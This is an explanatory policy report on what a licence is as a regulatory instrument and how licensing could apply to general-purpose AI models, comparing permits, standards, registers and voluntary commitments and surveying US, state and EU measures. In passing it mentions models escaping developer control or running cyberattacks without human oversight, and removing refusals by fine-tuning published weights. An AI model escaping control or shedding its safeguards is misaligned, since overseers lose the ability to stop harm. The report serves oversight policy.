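# What a licence is as a regulatory instrument, and what licensing a general-purpose AI model would require

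## What a licence is and how one works

A licence is permission that an authority gives a particular applicant to do something the law otherwise prohibits. Governments require licences for useful activities that can do serious damage if the wrong people carry them out, such as driving a car, practising medicine, selling a new drug or running a nuclear power station. Since 2023, some legislators, researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed requiring licences for the most capable AI models.

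### A prohibition and a permission

A licence is created in two legal steps. A law first forbids an activity to everyone, usually with a fine or a prison sentence behind the ban. An authority then lifts the ban for one named applicant, who may carry out the activity within the limits the licence sets, while it remains an offence for everybody else. The ban also makes enforcement easier, because a prosecutor dealing with an unlicensed pharmacy has to show only that it sold medicines without a licence, not that any customer came to harm. A licence does not usually excuse the holder from paying for damage, so a licensed driver who runs somebody over is still liable.

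Statutes tend to define the word more broadly. The main American definition is in section 551 of Title 5 of the US Code, part of the law on how federal agencies make decisions. In the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, "license" includes "an agency permit, certificate, approval, registration" and several other things, such as memberships and exemptions from a statute. The same section separately defines "licensing" as the agency's process for any of eleven official acts, which include renewing, amending, suspending and revoking a licence as well as granting or denying one.

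The European counterpart is the "authorisation scheme" in the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), usually known as the Services Directive, which limits how far member states may restrict businesses that sell services. The term covers any procedure that in effect obliges someone to obtain from an authority "a formal decision, or an implied decision" on whether they may start or carry on a service. The preamble gives licences as an example. Silence can count as an implied decision, because an application is treated as granted once the deadline for an answer has passed, unless the state has a public-interest reason for a different rule. That default is tolerable for a new hypermarket, but if it applied to dangerous products, a slow or understaffed regulator would approve some it had never examined.

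Both definitions are broad enough to include a register that accepts anyone who fills in the form. This report uses "licence" more narrowly, to mean permission to do something that is generally banned, where somebody has the power to refuse that permission.

### One medicine, from application to withdrawal

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the EU or the United States without approval. The history of one drug, Ocaliva (obeticholic acid), shows most of what can happen to a licence. Ocaliva treats primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease that gradually destroys the bile ducts in the liver and can lead to liver failure. Its developer, Intercept, obtained approval in both the EU and the United States in 2016.

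In the EU, an expert committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) examines the application and the European Commission takes the legal decision. In 2016 the company had limited evidence. According to the Cyprus Press and Information Office's *EMA recommends revoking conditional marketing authorisation for Ocaliva* (2024), the drug reduced the blood levels of two markers of liver damage, alkaline phosphatase and bilirubin. That reduction alone did not show that patients would live longer. The Commission granted a conditional authorisation, which, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, allowed doctors to prescribe the drug while data collection continued.

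A later trial, COBALT, failed to show that Ocaliva worked better than a placebo, as Pharma Manufacturing's *Ocaliva loses EU approval as Intercept awaits FDA decision* (2024) reported. EMA's *Ocaliva* records that on 27 June 2024 the committee recommended revocation because it found that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. The Commission revoked the authorisation on 30 August. Five days later the president of the EU's General Court suspended that decision, which made the authorisation valid again for the time being (EMA 2024). The suspension ended in late November, five months after the committee's advice and eight years after the authorisation was granted. BioWorld's *PBC therapy Ocaliva gets conditional nod revoked in Europe* reported that the company selling the drug in Europe had announced that the court would not extend the suspension.

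The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) amended its licence for Ocaliva before asking for the drug's withdrawal. In 2021, after identifying 25 cases of serious liver injury, it restricted Ocaliva to patients without advanced cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), as Epocrates' *Manufacturer pulls Ocaliva from U.S. market at request of FDA* (2025) recounts. The 2016 approval was "accelerated", and Intercept later applied for full approval. The FDA's outside advisers voted 10 to 1 against granting it. In November 2024, Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported, the agency sent a "complete response letter", its notice that it will not approve an application as it stands. This refusal did not cancel the accelerated approval. The FDA issued a safety warning in January 2025, and Intercept withdrew the drug at the agency's request in September 2025. By then the drug had been off the European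 market for more than nine months.

### The five features

Some licences are a formality and others are very hard to get and to keep. Five features account for much of the difference.

- The burden of proof lies with the applicant. If the evidence is missing or leaves the question open, the answer is no. American agencies generally work this way: US Legal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies* states the rule as one under which the person seeking a licence must prove eligibility to the agency's satisfaction.
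- An independent body can refuse. Whoever decides needs the legal power to say no, and needs to be free of the applicant's money and influence. An office that can only comment on an applicant's plans does not have this power, however expert its staff.
- Conditions are duties written into the licence that the holder must keep meeting. They let an authority say yes before it knows everything, as the Commission did with Ocaliva, and they give it a continuing flow of information afterwards.
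- Revocation withdraws a licence for good, and suspension withdraws it for a time. Either one puts the holder back under the general prohibition, so that carrying on becomes an offence again.
- Advance liability settles who pays for harm, up to what sum and from what funds, before the activity starts and as a term of the permission. Usually the applicant has to show financial security, which means insurance, a bond or a fund that proves the money will be there.

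"Advance liability" is this report's label for the whole arrangement, not a settled legal term. Lawyers discuss the parts under separate names, such as compulsory insurance and liability caps.

A licence can have some of these features and lack others. A learner driver has to pass a test, an examiner can fail the learner, and a court can later take the licence away. But in many countries a separate law on using vehicles on the road requires insurance, and the driving licence does not determine who pays after a crash. Under the EU's rule of approval by silence, an authority can still refuse an application, but the application is approved automatically if the authority misses its deadline, which greatly weakens the power to refuse in practice.

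### Control before harm and control after it

Licensing is a form of prior control, in which an authority examines an activity before anyone can be hurt by it. Later control applies to things already in use, through inspections, recalls, fines and lawsuits. American drug law moved from later control towards prior control within about a year, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing approval rules for advanced AI, describes how. In 1937 the firm S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a new liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. The firm had checked the liquid for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the shipments, but more than 100 people died.

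In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The requirement was weak at first because the FDA had only 60 days to reject an unsafe product. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

Requiring approval in advance burdens even applicants whose products are safe with fees and delay, and it deters some from applying at all. The European Union's Services Directive therefore lets a state require a licence only as an exception that it must justify. The scheme must not discriminate, an overriding public interest must call for it, and no milder measure may be enough, in particular because inspection afterwards would come "too late to be genuinely effective". The EU wrote this test for shops and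 consultancies, but it is a good general test of whether a licence is worth the burden. If officials can find a defect after the fact and undo the damage, they should probably wait, but they cannot undo the damage from a poison sold to children.

Prior control cannot find every defect, though, because some appear only in use or in studies that take years. The 2016 decision on Ocaliva, for example, could not have drawn on trial results that came later. A strong licence therefore also includes a good deal of later control, through monitoring duties backed by the threat of revocation.

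### How a general-purpose model is made and released

Applying that test to AI requires some knowledge of how a model is built and how it reaches its users. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and its uses are still open when its developer builds it. The model behind a chatbot is a set of files containing an enormous quantity of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that prediction more accurate. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months.

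Compute, the total amount of calculation in a training run, is the usual measure of the run's size and drives much of its cost. *Certified Safe* reports that the largest training investment was about $600,000 by 2017, while the most capable models of 2024 had cost more than $100 million each. A model's abilities come from training rather than being programmed one at a time, so developers learn what it can do by testing it, and they can miss some abilities.

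Fine-tuning changes how a model behaves by training it further on far less material. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, work through long tasks and decline dangerous requests. It costs much less than the original training, and a person who holds the weights can also use it to remove the refusals.

A developer can then offer the model in two main ways. If it hosts the model as a service, the weights stay on computers it controls, and users send in requests over the internet. The developer can keep records, cut off a customer, replace the model overnight or switch it off. If it publishes the weights for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Under the directive's test, inspecting a hosted model after release might still help if the harm is slow enough for someone to notice and stop it.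 The case for deciding before release is therefore much stronger when the weights are published.

### How the licensing idea reached AI

Licensing became a prominent proposal for AI on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from a commission, and asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were in charge, Altman first proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits.

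Altman proposed the licence for models that might come later, as companies approached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He did not think the models of 2023 needed one. Asked where to set the threshold, he said that basing it on compute would be easiest and basing it on capability would be more accurate. He suggested the ability to help create novel biological agents as one marker.

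Gary Marcus, a professor and frequent critic of the industry, wanted an FDA-style review before wide release. The developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software that an outsider built within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT, and that gave such systems access to source code and the internet. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men about creating a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular high-risk uses, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence.

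Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, announced a framework for legislation on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). The one-page text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal proposed that an independent oversight body license companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern data and report incidents, and the body could audit companies seeking licences. The framework did not mention revoking licences, which Altman and Graham had both called for in May. It provided for lawsuits and enforcement after harm had happened, but not for insurance or a fund set up beforehand.

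The framework did not become law, and Altman changed his position. At another Senate hearing, on 8 May 2025, he said that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Hawley later proposed mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply, in a bill summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

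A separate bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, goes much further. It would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and model reviews in place. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as in effect a permit system, in which the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which models count as "advanced" and could change the threshold as the technology develops.

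## How a licence differs from a permit, a standard, a registration and a voluntary commitment

A licence is one of the stricter ways to control a dangerous activity. Voluntary commitments, legal standards, registers and product certification by an outside body can all exist without anyone having the power to refuse permission. The names of these instruments don't reliably distinguish them, as the US Code's broad definition of "license" shows. It is more reliable to ask whether the activity may start before an official has decided anything, what happens if the official never answers, and who has to act to stop the activity.

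| Instrument | Can the activity start without an official decision? | If the official stays silent | Who must act to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Yes | It goes ahead | The company itself, unless some other law applies |
| Standard | Yes | It goes ahead | The authority, which must find a breach and prove it |
| Certification | Yes, unless a law makes the certificate compulsory | It goes ahead without a certificate, or waits if the certificate is compulsory | The certifier can withdraw the certificate, which halts the activity only if the certificate is compulsory |
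| Registration | Yes, once the company has filed the form | It goes ahead | The authority, usually under some other law |
| Permit | No | It usually waits, though some laws treat silence as approval | The authority can refuse, but only on the listed grounds |
| Licence | No | It waits | The authority can refuse, suspend or revoke, and the general ban then applies |

### Standards, registers, certificates and promises

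A standard is a rule that binds everyone who carries on an activity, without anybody having to apply. In the United States, for example, a car manufacturer certifies for itself that a new car meets the federal safety standards before selling it. The road safety agency tests some cars afterwards and can order a recall. In the European Union, a national authority has to approve the type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Both systems have detailed rules for brakes and seat belts, but if the regulator falls behind with its work, finished cars can't be sold in the European Union until they are approved, whereas in the United States they go on sale unchecked.

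Registration is a duty to tell an authority who is doing what. The authority accepts any complete and truthful form. American food factories register with the FDA, but a registration number does not mean that the agency has inspected or approved the factory. Inspectors can use the register to find factories, and can prove within minutes that a firm is missing from it. A legislature can also add stronger powers to registration. Since 2011 the FDA has been able to suspend a factory's registration when its food is likely to cause serious illness or death, and the factory then cannot sell food in the country. The FDA can therefore halt a business as a licensing authority can, but it has no chance to refuse the business entry in the first place.

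In certification, an outside body checks a product, person or organisation against a written standard and attests that it passed. A certificate is optional unless a law or a customer requires one. In the EU, for example, a manufacturer of gas boilers cannot sell a new model until an approved private laboratory has certified the design. The certificate then works as a permit, though unusually the applicant chooses and pays the examiner.

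A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the company can withdraw. Other law may still apply in a limited way. For example, American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a firm that advertised a safety audit it had never commissioned could face a case over the advertisement, though not over the missing audit itself.

### Permits

Lawyers and legislatures often use "permit" and "licence" for the same thing, but it is useful to distinguish them. A permit typically covers a defined act, and the authority issues it once the applicant meets criteria that the law lists in advance. If the drawings for a house extension comply with the building code, the office generally has to issue the building permit even if the official dislikes the design, and the owner can ask a court to order it. A licence covers a continuing activity and leaves the regulator room for judgement. Before a nuclear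 operator can run a reactor, the regulator has to decide whether the operator is competent and whether its evidence is good enough. The regulator then supervises the plant for decades.

Statutes often ignore this distinction between licences and permits. A fishing licence that any adult can buy at a counter is at most a permit in structure. An American landowner who wants to fill in a marsh may need an individual "permit" from the Army Corps of Engineers. That permit is a licence in structure, except that it covers a single project, because the Corps weighs the project against the public interest, attaches conditions and can later revoke its permission.

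In *The Permit Power Revisited* (2014), the American law professors Eric Biber and J. B. Ruhl use "permit" broadly, to mean an agency's discretionary permission to do something that a statute otherwise forbids. This is close to what "licence" means here. They place permits on a scale from general to specific. For a general permit, the agency studies a category of activity once, sets the terms, and lets anyone who fits the category go ahead with little or no paperwork. For a specific permit, it decides each application based on the applicant's circumstances. General permits work best for activities that are common, similar and individually almost harmless, and specific permits work best where the possible harm is large or varies a lot between applicants.

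The Army Corps of Engineers issues both individual and general permits. Its "nationwide permits" are general permits that cover routine work such as repairing an existing structure. For some of this work the builder has to notify the Corps first, but can generally start if the Corps hasn't replied within 45 days. In practice a general permit is much closer to a standard than to a licence, because work begins without an individual decision and officials have to look for people who break the terms.

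Biber and Ruhl were answering Richard Epstein, a libertarian legal scholar who had attacked permitting as a whole in 1995. Epstein thought that a government that believes a project will do harm should have to prove it in court, as a neighbour would, rather than make the owner wait and bargain for permission. Biber and Ruhl agreed that agencies can abuse their power over permits, but replied that Epstein had overlooked how varied permits are and how light the burden of a general permit can be.

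An AI regulator would probably need both general permits and individual decisions. A developer may fine-tune one model many times in a month, and no office could make a separate decision on every version. A general permit could cover small changes to a model that had already passed review, leaving individual decisions for new models and large changes.

### One safety rule written four ways

Suppose a legislature wants biosecurity experts to spend 200 hours attacking every new model before its release, and wants the developer to hold the model back if the experts get it to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. One developer, short of time, stops the testing after 40 hours because the experts have found nothing so far, and publishes the model's weights.

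If the rule is a standard, nobody is in a position to notice when the developer breaks it. To enforce it, an official would need a reason to investigate, then the test logs, then a case strong enough for court. The likely result is a fine a year or two after thousands of people have downloaded the model.

Suppose the legislature also requires the developer to register each model. The developer enters its name and address and the name of the model, and the office files the form. If the form also has a box for hours of testing, the developer could enter "40", which would give an alert official a reason to investigate, or "200", which would be a lie that is fairly easy to prosecute. The official would still need a separate power to stop the release, and would have to use it before Monday.

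Under a permit, the developer has to submit a test report and wait for approval before publishing the model. If the report shows 40 hours of testing and the law requires 200, the official refuses the permit. If the developer publishes anyway, the case against it is as simple as the one against an unlicensed pharmacy. But the office checks only the listed criteria. If the developer had hired cheap testers who spent 200 hours on clumsy attacks, the report would have met those criteria and the office would have had to issue the permit.

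A licensing authority can ask whether the model's testers were competent. It can refuse a licence, or grant one on condition that the developer continues the testing and hosts the model instead of publishing the weights. If the developer later stops testing, the authority can suspend the licence, and the developer then commits an offence unless it switches the model off.

A developer that forged its logs could get past all four on the first day. The licence also depends on officials who understand the tests well enough to judge them, and an authority without such people could delay careful developers for months and learn very little. A developer that has completed 200 good hours has to wait for a licence when it could release at once under the standard, and the people its model would help have to wait too.

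### A promise to the White House

The newest American measure is an accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

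The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

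Under the accord, a company can release a model without any official's approval, and the accord gives nobody the power to stop a company that misses a deadline. The commitments may still do some good, since auditors with access to a company can find problems that outsiders would miss. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Making the same terms binding would create a standard with a compulsory audit. The accord would become a permit or a licence only if a release needed prior approval.

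### State and European duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a standard that mainly requires disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model by the day they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. California does not examine the model before release, and the law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework, so a company with modest safety plans can comply by publishing and following them.

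New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and adds a register. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits examine companies that are already operating, and a developer can release a model without waiting for one.

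The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of knowing that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

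Notification here is a form of registration, because the provider does not have to wait for a reply. The other duties are standards, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but the model can stay on the market until it does. The scheme also includes a voluntary commitment, a code of practice that providers can choose to sign and use to show that they comply.

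### The FRONTIER Act: developers register and auditors need a licence

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to get comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the draft.

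Its duties grow with the size of the developer, and each tier carries the duties of the tier above it in the table.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
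| Very large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Retain a government-licensed auditor, which reports at least every six months on whether the safety measures are adequate |

Under the registration clause, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who receives it, cannot refuse a truthful one. The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. Breaking the safety and reporting duties can cost up to $1 million a day.

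The bill does create a licence, but for the auditors. An organisation that wants to assess the very large developers must show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Once licensed, the auditor must follow rules on conflicts of interest and reporting. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example, the auditor loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. The last ground does not apply if the auditor had pointed out the failing, recommended an adequate remedy, and been ignored.

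So the auditor carries the burden of proof, can be refused a licence, works under conditions and can lose its permission. But the FRONTIER Act makes a licensed auditor immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require. The June draft also provided for licensed auditors, but it had them both check that a developer had obeyed the law and judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The July bill lets other qualified outsiders check compliance.

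A licensed auditor cannot block a release. It reports problems and recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill penalises a developer for failing to reply, but sets no separate penalty for a reply that the auditor considers inadequate. If the auditor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

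The Secretary can then issue a stop order, which halts an activity that needed no permission to begin. The Secretary can do this only if the model poses a present or impending risk of contributing materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping to build a biological weapon, mounting a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. Defying an order can cost $10 million a day and bring up to ten years in prison.

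Those penalties are severe, but the government bears the burden of proof throughout. Delay also favours the developer, because the order lapses if the Secretary does nothing for 90 days, and the developer may then resume. When a licence expires, by contrast, the holder generally has to stop. Epstein would presumably prefer the bill's arrangement, since it makes the government justify each interference and lets a business carry on if there is no evidence against it. The weakness is that the evidence may come too late. An order covers fine-tuned versions of the model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not bind a stranger running a downloaded copy.

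The bill would also make it harder to create a licence for developers later. The stop order would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. States could not impose new rules requiring developers to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before building or releasing a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. They could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI.

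In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

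### A bill that requires a test but not a pass

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a testing bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (S. 2938), is the closest of these measures to a permit. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and give the department what it requests, which can include the code, training data and weights. Publishing an open-source model counts as deployment.

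The department would test systems against attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. But the bill does not make deployment depend on the report's findings, and nobody at the department decides whether a model is safe enough. The developer only has to take part and supply the materials, so it could release a model that had done terribly in every test.

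The bill is less clear about what happens if the department does not respond. It sets no deadline for a test and names no decision that a developer has to wait for. A company that had answered every request could argue that it was free to deploy while the department worked through a backlog. The department might reply that a company has not taken part in a testing programme until the testing is over, in which case the backlog would delay the release.

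The bill would create a permit if one more clause required the system to reach a stated score. It would create a licence if officials could also judge whether the tests were the right ones, set continuing duties and withdraw their consent. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including "certification procedures, licensing requirements" and other standards based on the test results. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and it too lapses in January if Congress does not pass it.

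## What would be licensed when the object is a general-purpose model

A licence has to specify what it covers, its licensed unit, precisely enough for an inspector to tell whether the system in use is the one the authority approved. For example, a developer might submit a model in March, retrain it slightly in April and connect it to customers' email in May. Even if Congress added a pass mark to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, someone would still have to decide whether the approval of the March model covers the system running in May.

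### What licences name in other fields

A licence for a medicine names a molecule and the diseases it may treat. A reactor licence names an operator, a design and a site, so an identical reactor at another site needs its own licence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that for an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a type, meaning the design of the aircraft and all its parts, and then separately approves the factory that makes the copies. Aviation law also requires a certificate for each finished aircraft, another for the airline and a licence for the pilot.

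Most of these units hardly change. A tablet sold this year contains the same molecule as the tablets in the original trial, so a report of liver damage in one patient is evidence about every other patient's tablets. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that regulators can pool evidence from thousands of people who received a drug or a hip implant only if the products were comparable.

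A drug's licence states its approved uses, but American doctors may also prescribe it for diseases the licence doesn't mention. The FDA can tolerate this partly because doctors are licensed too and patients can sue them. Carpenter and Ezell note that comparable institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to name

A developer can't list the uses of a general-purpose model, because customers are still inventing them. The developer could instead identify the model by its weights, using a short digital fingerprint that matches them exactly. But changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, and developers change the weights all the time.

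The fingerprint also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. The same weights can do far more harm with a web browser, a payment card and permission to run programs than they can in a chat window. Engineers call the software that connects a model to such tools, or to other models, scaffolding. Safeguards are often outside the weights too, so a developer could switch off a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents without changing the fingerprint.

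A model's performance also depends on how much computing power it gets while answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it replies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that models of this kind reliably do better on many tasks when they have longer to think. An authority that tested one with a minute of thinking per question might learn little about what the same weights could do with a day.

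Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous data about biological threats, and a much weaker model that has some of that data. Each model might pass a test on its own.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions in 2026

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. They group the conditions that make this work for medicines under scope, observability and enforceability.

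Scope means that the regulator can say which products and which firms the rules cover. Defining the products has probably become harder since 2024, because developers now offer agents with tools and long running times as well as chatbots. It has become easier to identify the firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, and New York has begun to register the large ones. The definitions of "large frontier developer" in the California, New York and Illinois laws largely match the one in the June federal draft, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model is a harder case, because it makes decisions that affect safety but often lacks the staff and the inside information to test the model properly.

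Observability means that the regulator can see what tests a firm has run and what they found. An American drug company must file with the FDA before it can start human trials, so the agency knows about a trial before the company has any results it could hide. A frontier developer in California has to publish a report on each new model, but it chooses most of the tests and writes up the results itself.

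Close observation is also expensive. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. Even the FDA can lack information about drugs it has approved. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises.

Enforceability means that the regulator can catch firms that skip the process. An unapproved medicine is hard to sell widely in secret, partly because insurers won't pay for it. A large training run is also hard to hide, since it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and often a cloud company that could report it. Fine-tuning a downloaded model is easier to hide because it takes far fewer chips and much less electricity, and a foreign laboratory may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

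Carpenter and Ezell thought the greatest obstacles were enforcement and the weakness of AI tests, which can't yet measure catastrophic risk the way drug trials measure liver damage. They did not conclude that approval was impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and regulators might learn from lighter rules first, although Carpenter and Ezell admit that this is a poor plan if society can't easily recover from the first severe accident. In 2026 the conditions hold fairly well for large companies and large data centres in the United States but badly for individual models, which is a good reason to consider licensing something other than models.

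### Six things a licence could name

| Licensed unit | What it catches | What it misses | When the decision falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Security, staff vetting, internal use and every model the company builds | Dangerous models from firms too small to need a licence; faults in one release, unless the licence also requires a decision on each | Before the company begins frontier work, and again at renewal |
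| Data centre | Large training runs, whoever rents the chips; poor physical security | Runs abroad or split between small sites; whatever happens after the weights leave | Before the site opens or accepts a large run |
| Training run | Theft and internal use of a model while it is still in development | Later changes; small models with dangerous skills | Before training, when nobody has a model to test |
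| Weights | Publication for download | Tools, outside safeguards and computing power at run time | After training, before release |
| Deployed system | The model together with its tools, filters and customers | Theft and internal use before launch; systems that strangers build from published weights | Before launch, and again after an important change |
| Use | Harm in a known setting, such as a hospital | Criminals, who won't apply; dangers that arise during training | When a customer puts the model to work |

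*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) proposed licences at three of these points, using Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where training takes place. OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model in an approved centre, and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith, then an analyst at the research organisation RAND, also described simpler versions. In one, the developer needs a licence only for deployment, but the authority can withhold it if training was unsafe or insecure. That would be less work for everyone, but the refusal would come too late if thieves had already copied the weights.

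There are other reasons to control development as well as deployment. Staff and outside testers use a model for months before its launch, so development and use overlap. Some developers may never launch their model, for instance if they use it to design drugs and sell the drugs. Governments already control some dangerous things during development. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to fly it, and a laboratory generally has to register before it may hold certain pathogens. However, an authority deciding before training has no model to test, so it has to judge the company's security, plans and forecasts.

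*Certified Safe* therefore splits the decision into stages, in a scheme based on the FAA's approval of aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would first need a training authorisation, which would record the timetable and the abilities it expected the model to gain. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements for the finished model and the experiments that would show it met them. The regulator would then issue a "model deployment card" stating how the developer may lawfully deploy the model, similar to the way a medicine licence pairs a molecule with its uses. *Certified Safe* lists internal use without permission among the scheme's main weaknesses.

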